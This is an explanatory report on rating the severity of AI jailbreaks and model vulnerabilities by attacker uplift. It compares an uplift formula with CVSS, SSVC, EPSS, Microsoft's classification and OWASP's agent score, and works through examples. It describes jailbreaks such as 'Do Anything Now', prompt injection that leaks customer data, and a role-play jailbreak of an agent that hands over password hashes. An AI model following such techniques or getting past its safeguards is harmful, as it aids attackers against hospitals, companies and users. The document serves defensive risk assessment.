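# Rating the severity of AI model vulnerabilities by the uplift they give attackers

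## What makes one model vulnerability more serious than another

Companies that build large AI models try to stop them from helping people break into computer systems, make weapons or do other serious harm, but people regularly find ways around the protections. Most of these findings matter little and a few could matter a great deal, so developers, outside researchers and governments all want a way to rate them. The ratings are partly adapted from the much older practice of scoring flaws in ordinary software, but they depend far more than software scores do on what an attacker could already do without the flaw.

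A model vulnerability is more serious when it gives attackers help they can't get elsewhere. Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), a draft five-level scale published in July 2026 by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses Log4Shell as an example. Log4Shell is a flaw in Log4j, a logging component that a great many Java programs use, and it became public in December 2021. Tricking a model into finding the flaw rates zero today, because every scanner detects it and anyone can read about it. The same trick would have rated higher in December 2021, on Anthropic's assumption that no other tool or model could find the flaw then, even though the model's output would have been the same.

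Severity ratings go out of date. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, warned in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that a capability that is advanced today may later become common defensive practice.

### Safeguards and the ways past them

A safeguard is any measure that stops a model from giving dangerous help. Developers use several at once. They train the model to refuse and run classifiers, smaller AI systems that check a conversation as it happens and block the dangerous parts. They also restrict who can use the strongest models and review past use for signs of abuse. In a May 2025 report on its safeguards, Anthropic also listed a bug bounty (a reward for outsiders who find weaknesses) and a procedure for responding quickly.

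A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Nobody in the field expects to eliminate jailbreaks. The Washington think tank CNAS argues in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) that this is because models learn the boundary between answering and refusing from training examples, and better examples sharpen that boundary but never make it exact.

Jailbreaks range from narrow ones, which work on one harmful request or a few, to universal ones, which work on many different requests. CNAS's example of a universal jailbreak is "Do Anything Now", a block of text from ChatGPT's early days that users could add to questions about hacking, biological weapons or prohibited sexual content to get an answer to any of them. The meaning of "universal" varies a little. CNAS applies it to a jailbreak that works across many requests, perhaps in unrelated fields, while Anthropic's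 *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) applies it to a prompt that unblocks one whole class of harmful behaviour.

Anthropic also describes a minor kind of jailbreak, which gets through only blocked requests that fall in what it calls the safety margin. These requests are probably harmless, but developers set their classifiers to block them to be sure of catching dangerous ones. A jailbreak of this kind defeats the safeguard but gives the attacker almost no uplift.

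Breadth, the number of distinct harmful tasks that one jailbreak works on, is one of several factors in its severity. Anthropic calls universal jailbreaks the most concerning category, but its draft scale also lets raters raise the level of a narrow or unreliable technique if, for example, it uncovers a new and hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software.

A model vulnerability is a weakness in a model or its safeguards that someone can exploit to cause harm. The Frontier Model Forum's issue brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) classifies jailbreaks as vulnerabilities, along with data poisoning, which means tampering with the material a model learns from. It distinguishes vulnerabilities from threats, such as potential attackers, and from "capabilities of concern", such as skill at offensive hacking. Rating a vulnerability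 requires considering all three, because the danger a weakness poses depends on what the model can do and who might exploit it.

### Severity, likelihood and harm already done

Severity is how much harm a vulnerability could lead to. It is separate from the likelihood of that harm, though people conflate the two in everyday talk. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a standard test of how well models resist jailbreaks, treats risk as a combination of the likelihood of a hazardous outcome and the severity of its consequences. It also distinguishes hazards, which are categories of harm such as violent crime, from attacks, which are methods of drawing that harm out of the model, such as role-play.

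The benchmark measures how much worse a model's behaviour gets when testers rewrite a harmful request as an attack. It classifies each response as violating or non-violating. The results are good evidence of how often safeguards fail but weak evidence of severity, because a response counts as one violation whether it gives information anyone could look up or information nobody else could supply.

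Severity scales also reflect likelihood to some extent. Anthropic's scale includes discoverability, meaning how easily an attacker can find or obtain a jailbreak, which affects the chance of harm more than its size. Including it makes sense because people are supposed to use the level to decide how urgently to act. However, a single level can then stand for either a terrible outcome that few people could bring about or a milder one that anyone could.

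A vulnerability is also different from an incident, in which harm happened or nearly happened, because a vulnerability may go unused until someone fixes it. The Frontier Model Forum wants formal reporting of incidents above a set threshold and voluntary sharing of near-misses and early warning signs. Raters usually have to grade a jailbreak before anyone has used it, so they must estimate the harm it could do. Evidence of real use still changes the response. Anthropic's example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that someone is actively using to devastating effect on power grids or banks.

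### Added harm

The quantity to estimate is marginal uplift: the increase in an attacker's ability to do harm compared with what they could do without the vulnerability. For a jailbreak, over a fixed period such as a year, the harm that follows from it is:

Added harm = sum over attacker groups of (number who try) × (success rate with the jailbreak − success rate without it) × (harm per success)

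In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of cyberattack. They multiplied four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. They compared the result with a baseline in which attackers make little or no use of AI. Their companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), sets out the same steps in general form. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a similar comparison, in which a developer estimates the risk with its safeguarded assistant on the market and subtracts the risk without it.

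The comparison for a single jailbreak is narrower than either of these, because the model is on the market in both cases and only the jailbreak differs. Attackers in 2026 can choose from many AI models, so comparing against a world without AI would attribute to one jailbreak all the help they already get from other models.

The sum runs over groups because attackers differ so much in skill. Murray and colleagues use a five-level scale that runs from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable state institutions. Clear instructions might greatly improve an amateur's chances and do nothing for a state team. Output that is half wrong helps experts more, since only they can pick out the correct half, and Anthropic scores such output lower for that reason. A rater can't assume that beginners always gain most, because Murray and colleagues found that uplift didn't consistently favour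 weaker or stronger attackers across their nine models.

Skill at attacking is also different from skill at jailbreaking. An experienced intruder may be bad at jailbreaking a language model, and someone good at it may not know how to use the resulting code. Anthropic scores the two skills separately. Both affect the success rate in the formula, because an attacker who cannot get the jailbreak to work gains nothing from it.

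The number of people who try an attack depends on how widely the technique is known. That number is close to zero if one trusted researcher holds the technique in confidence. Once somebody posts the prompt on a public forum, anyone with a motive could try it, although most people who read about a jailbreak have no wish to attack anything.

Subtracting the success rate without the jailbreak accounts for counterfactual availability, which is whether, and how easily, an attacker could get the same help elsewhere. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon got Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, the success rates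 with and without the jailbreak are nearly equal for those tasks, and the added harm is close to zero. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and its test covers only the outputs in the Amazon report, so it doesn't show whether the technique could have drawn out something that the weaker models could not match.

Help that attackers could get elsewhere affects how serious a vulnerability is, even if they would have to pay for that help. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI tested the safeguards of four leading models for its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Two of them, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, withstood the attacks. Getting past the safeguards of either of the others, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, cost less than $300. An attacker who can't get past one model's safeguards can therefore pay to get past another's. How much this raises their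 chances of success depends on how good the second model is at the task, which can't be inferred from the price of breaking in.

The last term, harm per success, needs a unit. Murray and colleagues use economic damage per year, and the example safety case allows for deaths or money. Either unit works for comparing vulnerabilities within one field. Comparing a jailbreak that helps with hacking to one that helps somebody culture a pathogen requires a common unit, or at least a judgement about how to weigh one harm against the other.

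A jailbreak can also change who attacks, how often and whom. Raters can account for this in the formula by giving such cases their own line in the sum. People who attack only because the jailbreak exists would have done no harm otherwise, so their success rate without it is zero. The same applies to extra attacks by existing criminals and to attacks on large, well-defended victims that the attackers would previously have left alone. These lines can matter as much as the improvement in any single attack. In the models of Murray and colleagues, all four factors contributed to the rise in risk and none dominated, though they call the results tentative and advise against basing decisions on the exact figures.

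### Doing something new and doing more of the same

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways a model can help an attacker. Capability uplift improves people's skills, so that more of them can launch sophisticated attacks. For example, an amateur might become able to find an unknown flaw in a web browser. Throughput uplift increases the speed and scale of attacks. A fraud gang that already writes convincing phishing emails could write a thousand in the time it used to take to write ten.

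In the formula, capability uplift mostly raises the success rate from near zero, while throughput uplift mostly adds attempts, each about as likely to succeed as before. Throughput uplift can be more serious, because a modest attack repeated very many times can do more damage than a single brilliant one.

When Rodriguez and colleagues tested an experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, it solved 11 of 50 security challenges, including only one of the 12 hard ones. They concluded that AI at that point mainly gave attackers speed and scale. That finding is now out of date. By June 2026 Anthropic was describing Claude Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5, as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. A jailbreak that reaches abilities at that level could give capability uplift to almost anyone, which was hardly true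 of a jailbroken Gemini 2.0 Flash.

The line between gaining throughput and gaining a capability blurs once cost is considered. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the main danger of advanced AI here is a collapse in the cost of the difficult stages of an attack. Finding an unknown flaw can take an expert months. If AI cuts that to an afternoon, the expert gains throughput, but a small gang that could never have paid for months of expert time gains a capability. Anthropic's scale reflects this overlap by giving its top score for "capability gain" both to a jailbreak that produces expert-level work and to one that significantly speeds up existing experts, provided that misuse would have severe consequences.

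### Who needs a rating, and for what

A developer needs to know what to fix first and how fast. Anthropic says it will begin deploying preliminary mitigations immediately once it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class. Rating every vulnerability as urgent would be a poor precaution, because fixes can also interrupt harmless work. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupts more harmless coding and debugging. Some of the people it interrupts are defenders looking for flaws to patch. The added-harm formula does not include this loss, so a developer has to weigh it separately.

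The rating can decide whether a researcher who reports a jailbreak earns a bounty, how large it is, and whether anyone acts on the report. Some programmes offer no bounty, however. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* points out that Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 pays nothing. Anyone can submit to that programme without signing a confidentiality agreement, and can report the same jailbreak to other affected companies. A published scale would give researchers grounds to challenge a rating they think is too low, rather than having to take the company's word for it as they do with a private scale.

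Governments have to decide whether to step in, as the United States did in June 2026 when export controls led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 for every user. CNAS lists responses ranging from patching the jailbreak, to checking users' identities, to cutting off public access. Officials can also leave the model alone and help the likely targets of attacks strengthen their defences. To choose among these responses, officials need to know whether one developer's "high" means the same as another's, and a company's private ranking of its own bugs doesn't show that.

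According to Anthropic, the industry had no agreed way to describe a jailbreak's severity in June 2026. By November, the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a framework, as Ferreira reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (2026). It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, and is based on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard 0 to 10 severity score for software flaws.

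## How software vulnerabilities are scored and what carries over to models

CVSS belongs to FIRST, a US non-profit that helps computer security incident response teams. Software vendors and public bodies such as the US National Vulnerability Database publish CVSS scores, and security teams use them to decide which vulnerabilities to fix first. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023) specifies the current version, 4.0. Version 3.1, from 2019, has a simpler formula, so it is easier to see what a score depends on.

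### What the metrics cover

A rater scores a flaw by choosing a value for each of a fixed set of metrics. The core metrics, called Base metrics, describe the flaw itself. Some measure exploitability, or how easily an attacker can use the flaw. They cover whether the attack works over the internet or requires touching the device, whether the attacker must defeat a built-in protection, what account privileges the attacker needs, and whether a victim has to do something, such as open a file. Version 4.0 adds a metric for conditions outside the attacker's control, such as timing that works only occasionally.

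The other Base metrics measure three kinds of impact. Confidentiality covers whether attackers can read information they shouldn't see, integrity whether they can alter it, and availability whether they can stop the system from working. The rater sets each to None, Low or High. In version 4.0 the rater does this twice, once for the system that contains the flaw and once for any other systems it affects. Both ratings matter for flaws like one in VMware's software, which FIRST scored 9.9. It could let someone inside one virtual machine take over the physical computer that hosts it, along with everything else running there.

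Two other groups of metrics adjust the Base score. The Threat group in version 4.0 has one metric, Exploit Maturity, which records whether anyone has reported attacks, whether only demonstration code is public, or neither. The Environmental metrics let an organisation adapt the score to its own systems. It might lower the score of a network flaw on a machine with no internet connection, or raise the score of a flaw that normally requires administrator rights if its system gives everyone those rights by default.

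Vendors and databases usually publish only the Base score, since they can't know each customer's situation. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* describes Base scores as a worst case that ignores where the software runs, and urges customers to add the Threat and Environmental metrics. If they don't, version 4.0 defaults to the worst case, in which attackers are already using the flaw and the affected system is critical.

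### Heartbleed in version 3.1

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, a library that many web servers use to encrypt traffic. An attacker could send a server a short message that claimed to be long, and the server would reply with up to 64 kilobytes of its own memory, which might contain passwords or encryption keys. For a flaw like this, whose effects stay within one system, NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* give the Base score as follows:

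Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − Confidentiality) × (1 − Integrity) × (1 − Availability)]

Exploitability = 8.22 × Attack Vector × Attack Complexity × Privileges Required × User Interaction

The Base score is the sum of Impact and Exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10. If Impact is 0, the Base score is 0.

Each metric value has a fixed number. In the worked examples in FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System v3.1* (2019), Heartbleed gets the worst value on every exploitability metric. The attack works over a network (0.85), it isn't complex (0.77), and it needs no privileges (0.85) and no action by a victim (0.85). Confidentiality is High (0.56), because the leaked memory could include an administrator's password. Integrity and Availability are both None (0), because the attacker can't change anything or shut the server down. So:

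Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (0.44 × 1 × 1)] = 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

Base score = 3.60 + 3.89 = 7.49, which rounds up to 7.5

That puts Heartbleed in the "High" band, which runs from 7.0 to 8.9. Shellshock, a flaw in the Bash command shell, is just as easy to exploit but gives the attacker complete control of the system, so all three of its impact metrics are High and it scores 9.8.

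The constants in the formula come from expert judgement. FIRST's working group sorted real vulnerabilities into severity bands, then had the constants tuned until the formula put each combination of metrics in the intended band or within half a point of it. The score therefore ranks flaws by expert judgement rather than measuring how much harm they do. A score of 8 doesn't mean twice the harm of a score of 4.

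Version 3.1 can then adjust the score for time. An official fix multiplies it by 0.95, which takes Heartbleed from 7.5 to 7.2.

### How version 4.0 gets its number

CVSS 4.0 replaces the formula with a lookup table. The metrics allow about 15 million combinations, which FIRST's group sorted into 270 sets of roughly equal severity, called MacroVectors. Experts ranked the sets from least to most severe by comparing examples from them, and the group spread the ranked sets over the scale from 0 to 10. The worst flaw in a set gets the set's score, and milder flaws score slightly less, depending on how far they are from the worst one.

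Heartbleed falls in a set that scores 8.8, according to a copy of the table that khulnasoft posted in *Update cvss.js*. The worst flaw in that set would also let an attacker alter some data and shut the server down. Heartbleed does neither, so it is three steps below the worst flaw on impact, out of a possible eight. The next set down on impact scores 8.0, which is 0.8 lower, and three eighths of 0.8 is 0.3. The method averages that 0.3 with the results of the same calculation for the three other groups of metrics that have a lower set. Heartbleed has the worst values in all three, so each contributes zero and the average is 0.075. Subtracting that from 8.8 gives 8.725, which rounds to 8.7.

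Evidence about real attacks affects the score much more in this version. If nobody had published exploit code for Heartbleed or reported an attack, the same method would give it 6.6, or "Medium".

### Scoring a jailbreak that yields dangerous text

Suppose a jailbreak gets a hosted chatbot to write accurate instructions for breaking into a hospital's network. The jailbreak works over the internet on the first try, needs no special privileges and requires no action by another user. Its exploitability score is 3.89, which is the highest possible and the same as Heartbleed's.

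The jailbreak scores 0.0 under CVSS version 3.1. All three impact metrics are None because the attacker hasn't read anybody's private data, altered anything on the developer's servers or interrupted the service. Version 4.0 gives the same result. The calculator code that Debian distributes returns 0.0 whenever all six of that version's impact metrics are None. Jailbreaks that made the chatbot swear or produce instructions for making a biological weapon would also score 0.0.

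A rater who finds this absurd could stretch the definitions. Confidentiality covers restricted information that reaches people without permission to see it, and dangerous instructions are arguably restricted information. Or the rater could count the hospital's network as one of the other systems that suffer, or use the Safety value that version 4.0 provides for physical injury. These readings give very different scores in version 4.0:

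| How the rater treats the jailbreak | Score |
|---|---|
| No impact on any system | 0.0 |
| The hospital's network counts as an affected system, with High impact on all three metrics | 7.9 |
| The text counts as a serious leak of restricted information | 8.7 |
| The Safety value applies, with no other impact | 8.9 |

The stretched readings avoid a score of zero, but none of their scores depends on how much the text helps an attacker. Under the leak reading, a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell would have scored 8.7 in December 2021 and would still score 8.7 today, when any scanner can find the flaw.

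### Whether the Safety value helps

The Safety value is the closest CVSS comes to measuring harm to people. It applies when exploiting a flaw could predictably cause at least one major injury, a threshold that FIRST takes from the industrial safety standard IEC 61508. Adding it to a flaw with no other impact raises the score from 0.0 to 8.9, just below "Critical".

Under FIRST's conditions, however, it does not apply to dangerous text. The flaw has to affect the integrity or availability of the vulnerable system, and a chatbot that writes harmful instructions is still intact and running. The injury also has to be predictable, but an injury from written instructions depends on whether someone follows them, how skilled that person is and who tries to stop the attempt. Injury is also too narrow a measure, because help with robbing a bank might do enormous damage without injuring anyone.

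Another problem is that only the customer can add Safety to a CVSS score, on the assumption that the customer runs the system and knows who could get hurt. A vendor can note a safety risk, but the note doesn't affect the score. The hospital in the example may never have used the chatbot, in which case it isn't a customer and has no score to adjust.

The Safety value works well when a model controls equipment. If a jailbreak made an AI system send wrong commands to warehouse robots, it would affect the system's integrity and could predictably injure people working nearby. Version 4.0 can score such a jailbreak much as it would score a flaw in any other industrial controller.

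### Which of CVSS's assumptions hold for models

The zero comes from one assumption, that harm happens to computer systems. CVSS makes several others, and some of them fit models better.

FIRST defines the CVSS Base metrics as qualities of a vulnerability that stay constant over time and across users. Heartbleed fits this definition because every copy of a given OpenSSL release contains the same faulty code. A vulnerability in a model that people download and run without modifying it also fits. The definition doesn't suit hosted models, because the developer can retrain a classifier overnight without changing the model's name, and a prompt that gave attackers little help with one model may give them much more with its more capable successor. A rating for a hosted model therefore needs a date and a record of which model and safeguards the rater tested.

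The assumption of repeatable behaviour holds only partly for models. In CVSS, an attacker can expect a low-complexity attack to succeed every time. Model outputs are partly random, so the same prompt may fail nine times and work on the tenth. Version 4.0 has a metric value for attacks that may need several attempts, which would lower Heartbleed's score from 8.7 to 8.2. The reduction is the same whether the attack works half the time or once in ten thousand tries, which is too crude for jailbreaks. If a jailbreak works 5% of the time and each attempt is independent, an attacker has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 60 attempts. Whether they can make 60 attempts depends on how quickly the developer notices and bans them, and CVSS has no metric for that.

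The assumption about where harm happens fails for text but holds for agents, which are AI systems that can run commands or use other software. A jailbroken agent with access to a company's files could leak or delete them, and CVSS can score both kinds of harm. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) gives the example of a jailbreak that works on both a customer service chatbot and a model with autonomous access to the systems a business runs on, where the risks are very different. The Environmental metrics are meant to capture such differences, but the article predicts that most organisations will skip them for jailbreaks, as they have for software.

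CVSS also assumes that a flaw can be patched. The developer of a hosted model can update a safeguard for every user at once, whereas a software patch protects only those who install it. But a fix for a jailbreak is rarely complete. Anthropic trained its new classifier against the technique in the Amazon report, but someone may find a variation that gets through. Resilient Cyber also cites a 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, the US standards institute, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. The developer can't force a fix onto models that people have already downloaded. Patching a server stops it from leaking, but fixing a model doesn't take back what it has already written, so an attacker who saved the instructions for the hospital's network still has them.

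Under CVSS, a flaw's severity doesn't depend on rival products. Heartbleed would score 7.5 even if every other encryption library had the same flaw. This makes sense for software because an attacker who wants the data on a particular server gains nothing from a flaw in a different server. But an attacker who wants dangerous information doesn't care which model supplies it, so the severity of a flaw in one model does depend on what other models supply.

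CVSS contains a small version of uplift. FIRST tells raters to count only what the attacker gains from the exploit. If an attacker could already read a database and the flaw lets them change it, the rater scores integrity and leaves confidentiality at None. For a jailbreak, the rater has to subtract everything the attacker could get from search engines, textbooks, experts and other models, which is much harder to establish than the permissions on one database.

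Finally, CVSS assumes an expert attacker. Raters must assume that the attacker knows everything about the flaw and a good deal about the target, and they ignore how anyone would discover the flaw. This keeps scores consistent, and it's reasonable for software because someone can write an exploit once and share it with people who don't understand it. For jailbreaks, however, it leaves out how hard the technique is to find and whether the person using it can act on the answer, both of which matter a great deal. The Exploit Maturity metric accounts for a little of this, since it reflects whether easy-to-use attack tools are available.

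CVSS's disclosure rule carries over to models unchanged. Anyone who publishes a CVSS score must also publish its vector string, a line of abbreviations that lists the value of every metric. A reader who thinks Heartbleed deserved more than 7.5 can see that the rater set Integrity to None and dispute that value. Jailbreak ratings in the same form would show whether two raters disagree about what the model can do or about what attackers already have.

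### An early test on 56 attacks

*On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (Mansour Bahar and Wazan, 2024) tests existing schemes on 56 attacks against language models, eight from each of seven types. The types include jailbreaks, prompt injection (hiding instructions in material that a model reads), data poisoning, and extraction (copying a model by querying it). The paper scores each attack under CVSS, SSVC, which sorts flaws by the response they need, and two older schemes, DREAD and the OWASP Risk Rating.

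Scoring the attacks by hand would have taken experts months, so the researchers used three AI systems, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity, then averaged the answers and checked the reasoning themselves. The scores varied very little from one attack to another. Schemes with broadly worded factors separated the attacks better than schemes such as CVSS, which have narrow, fixed options.

The result fits the analysis above, since metrics designed for servers and networks would barely distinguish one attack on a model from another. But it is weak evidence on its own, because averaging three sets of answers and rounding them reduces variation under any scoring scheme. The study also had no separate measure of how harmful each attack was, so it can't show how much the scores should have varied.

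The AI raters were only partly reliable. Mansour Bahar and Wazan checked them against nine known software flaws that already had official ratings. The raters reproduced every CVSS value for seven of the nine, but those ratings had been public for years and the raters may have seen them in training. On SSVC, they matched every value for only one flaw, though they matched 27 of the 36 values overall. Mansour Bahar and Wazan attribute the differences mainly to changes since the original ratings, such as attackers losing interest in an old flaw. A better test would have human experts rate specific jailbreaks of specific models and compare the ratings with measured uplift.

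### EPSS and the chance of an attack

Security teams have long complained that CVSS is a poor guide to what they should fix first. Resilient Cyber cites research that found that choosing flaws by CVSS severity alone is no better than choosing at random. One reason is that a Base score doesn't reflect whether anyone is exploiting the flaw.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given published flaw in the next 30 days. It uses more than 1,400 features of the flaw and data from companies that monitor attacks. According to Resilient Cyber, EPSS can help an organisation cover the same amount of risk as a CVSS-based strategy with an eighth of the work. It doesn't estimate how much damage an attack would do or whether the flawed system matters to the organisation.

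A similar forecast for jailbreaks would help estimate the number of people who try, which is one term in the added-harm formula, but it would be hard to build. EPSS is trained on a large public catalogue of flaws and on data from sensors that detect internet attacks. Jailbreak attempts happen in conversations that only the developer can see, and if the model has been downloaded, not even the developer can see them. Developers could pool their records, but they would have to decide what counts as exploitation. People constantly try well-known jailbreaks, mostly from curiosity, so a forecast of use would be close to 100% for any popular one and almost useless for estimating harm.

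### SSVC and decisions without a score

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) produces a recommended action instead of a score. The user works through a decision tree, a short series of questions in which each answer narrows the possible actions. The tree that the US cybersecurity agency CISA publishes covers whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, how much control it gives them, and how badly it could affect essential services and public well-being. The actions range from tracking the flaw to fixing it as soon as possible. Resilient Cyber reports that a CISA directive, BOD 26-04, has replaced the US government's CVSS-based rules for fixing flaws with SSVC.

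SSVC's decision trees have advantages for jailbreaks. A developer deciding whether to retrain a classifier and a government deciding whether to restrict a model have different options, and SSVC lets each use its own tree. Nobody has to convert a rough judgement about uplift into a score with a decimal place. A tree can also include a question that overrides the others, so that even a narrow or unreliable jailbreak gets the most urgent response if someone is already using it to attack a power grid.

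SSVC, which Carnegie Mellon University's security coordination centre (CERT/CC) helped to create, also takes a wider view of harm. CERT/CC's *Safety Impact*, part of the SSVC documentation, includes physical injury, environmental damage to other parties, and the collapse of social systems such as elections or the financial grid. This still fits jailbreaks imperfectly, because the entry on social systems covers those that the flawed software supports, and a bank that criminals rob with a chatbot's help may not use the chatbot at all.

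Resilient Cyber notes that SSVC depends on data about each flaw that is still incomplete. Its decision trees can also differ between organisations, which makes them a poor basis for comparison, so they wouldn't help a government that wants to know whether two developers mean the same thing by "high".

The larger problem is that a decision tree misses any harm its questions don't cover. CERT/CC's *cvss v4* documentation rewrites CVSS 4.0 as decision tables that lead to a rating such as "High" without calculating a score. The questions stay the same, so a jailbreak that yields dangerous text still has no impact to enter. SSVC's question about how much control a flaw gives over the system has the same weakness.

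SSVC is still the better starting point for deciding what to do about a jailbreak, because changing a question in a tree is easier than rebuilding a formula or a table of 270 ranked sets. Adapting it would mean replacing the question about control with one about what the jailbreak lets an attacker do that they couldn't do otherwise. For a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell today, the answer is "nothing", and the tree could end there.

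## Sorting reports: flaws in the system and flaws in the safeguards

Many reports about AI systems can be rated without judging uplift. *Beyond CVSS* (Barlow, 2026) gives the example of a customer service chatbot that can look up orders. An attacker sends it instructions that make it return another customer's order details. CVSS can score this data leak like a leak from any other web service.

A rater does need to judge uplift for a jailbreak that gets the same chatbot to write instructions for breaking into a hospital's network, because the victim would be the hospital. So the rater first has to decide whether a report describes a flaw in the system, which harms the people who use or run it, or a flaw in the safeguards, which helps someone harm others.

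Barlow, who writes for the bug bounty company Intigriti, similarly separates "AI security" findings, which Intigriti scores with CVSS, from "AI safety" findings, which it scores by outcome. Her safety group includes hateful language as well as safeguard flaws that help attackers. Hateful language would embarrass a company far more in marketing for a children's book than on an internal page. Uplift is the wrong measure for that harm too, because the harm depends on the audience and involves no attack on anybody else. Intigriti works with each customer to write a severity table based on that customer's worst cases. The table suits a company protecting its reputation, but it doesn't measure how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities.

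### Why the name of the attack doesn't settle it

Sending every prompt injection to CVSS and every jailbreak to an uplift judgement would missort some reports, because the same technique can do both kinds of harm. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security, describes an attacker who uses role-play to jailbreak a company's data analysis agent and then gets it to hand over password hashes (scrambled copies of passwords). This is a jailbreak, but the victim is the company that runs the agent, and CVSS can score the loss.

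Published lists of AI threats often group attacks in ways that hide this difference. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) puts prompt injection and jailbreaking together under "Misuse", alongside deepfakes and disinformation. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) sorts attacks by technical method, which helps engineers build defences but doesn't identify the victim.

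NIST's 2025 taxonomy has a more useful grouping. According to *Securing AI Systems*, it sorts attacks by the attacker's objective and lists misuse separately from attacks on availability, integrity and privacy. The last three closely match the impact metrics in CVSS. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) likewise finds that some machine-learning failures expose sensitive information, corrupt decisions or interrupt a service in ways that fit the established categories. Misuse is the objective that needs an uplift judgement. NIST also lists supply chain attacks, in which someone tampers with a component before it reaches the system. These may or may not need an uplift judgement, depending on what the tampering achieves.

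### Microsoft's severity classification

Microsoft (2023) introduced its classification for AI systems to supplement its ratings for ordinary software, which already covered problems such as direct theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. The current version covers both security flaws and harmful content, but only the security flaws get a severity level: Critical, Important, Moderate or Low.

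"Inference manipulation" is a group of security flaws that let an attacker change the model's response to a particular request without changing the model. It includes prompt injection and small alterations to an input, such as an image, that make the model misread it. Microsoft rates these flaws by their consequences. A flaw is Critical if an attacker can steal another user's data, or take privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the victim doing anything, and Important if the victim has to click on something. The order-lookup flaw would be Critical, since the customer whose details leak plays no part in the attack.

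The other group is "inferential information disclosure", in which an attacker works out hidden information by querying the model. The level depends on what the attacker learns and how sensitive it is. Reconstructing confidential training records is rated Important, while learning only whether a confidential record was in the training data is rated Moderate. Copying a model is Critical if its weights are confidential and Low if they are public. Microsoft doesn't count extracting a system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, as a vulnerability, and Anthropic also excludes it from its jailbreak scale.

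For harmful content, Microsoft decides only whether a report is in scope for investigation. Two of its content categories come close to a test of uplift. To qualify, material on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons has to include information that isn't readily available to the public. "Malicious Uses" covers content that significantly reduces the effort, expertise or resources needed to do harm, particularly if it supplies instructions or tools that the public can't easily get.

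Microsoft therefore considers counterfactual availability, but mainly to decide whether a report is in scope. A jailbreak that saves a fraudster a month's work and one that gives a beginner a new way to make a pathogen could both be in scope, and the classification gives no way to rank them. Microsoft also doesn't specify whether help from a rival company's model counts as publicly available, which could decide many cases.

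### OWASP's score for agents

The AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) scores flaws in agents from 0 to 10. Version 0.8 is dated 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). AIVSS is based on the idea that a flaw does more damage in a system that can act by itself. OWASP compares a database flaw in a passive reporting tool with the same flaw in an agent that can read the database, interpret the contents and email them to a competitor.

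The rater begins with the flaw's CVSS 4.0 score, then gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors. For the order-lookup chatbot, assume that it can only read records, remembers nothing after a conversation ends and keeps incomplete logs. Reasonable values would be:

| Factor | What it covers | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acting without human approval | 1.0 |
| Tools | Range and power of the tools it can use | 0.0 |
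| Language | Ordinary language directly controls its actions | 1.0 |
| Context | Using information about its surroundings to decide what to do | 0.0 |
| Non-determinism | Giving different results for the same input | 1.0 |
| Opacity | Difficulty of tracing why it acted | 0.5 |
| Persistence | Keeping memory over time | 0.5 |
| Identity | Switching roles or permissions | 0.0 |
| Multi-agent | Working with other agents | 0.0 |
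| Self-modification | Changing its own instructions, tools or code | 0.0 |
| **Sum** | | **4.0** |

OWASP then calculates the points that the agent's features add, which it calls the Agentic AI Risk Score (AARS), and the final score:

AARS = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS score + AARS) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration or detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.50 if nobody knows of an exploit. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or absent defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. A rater with no better information uses the defaults of 0.97 and 1.00.

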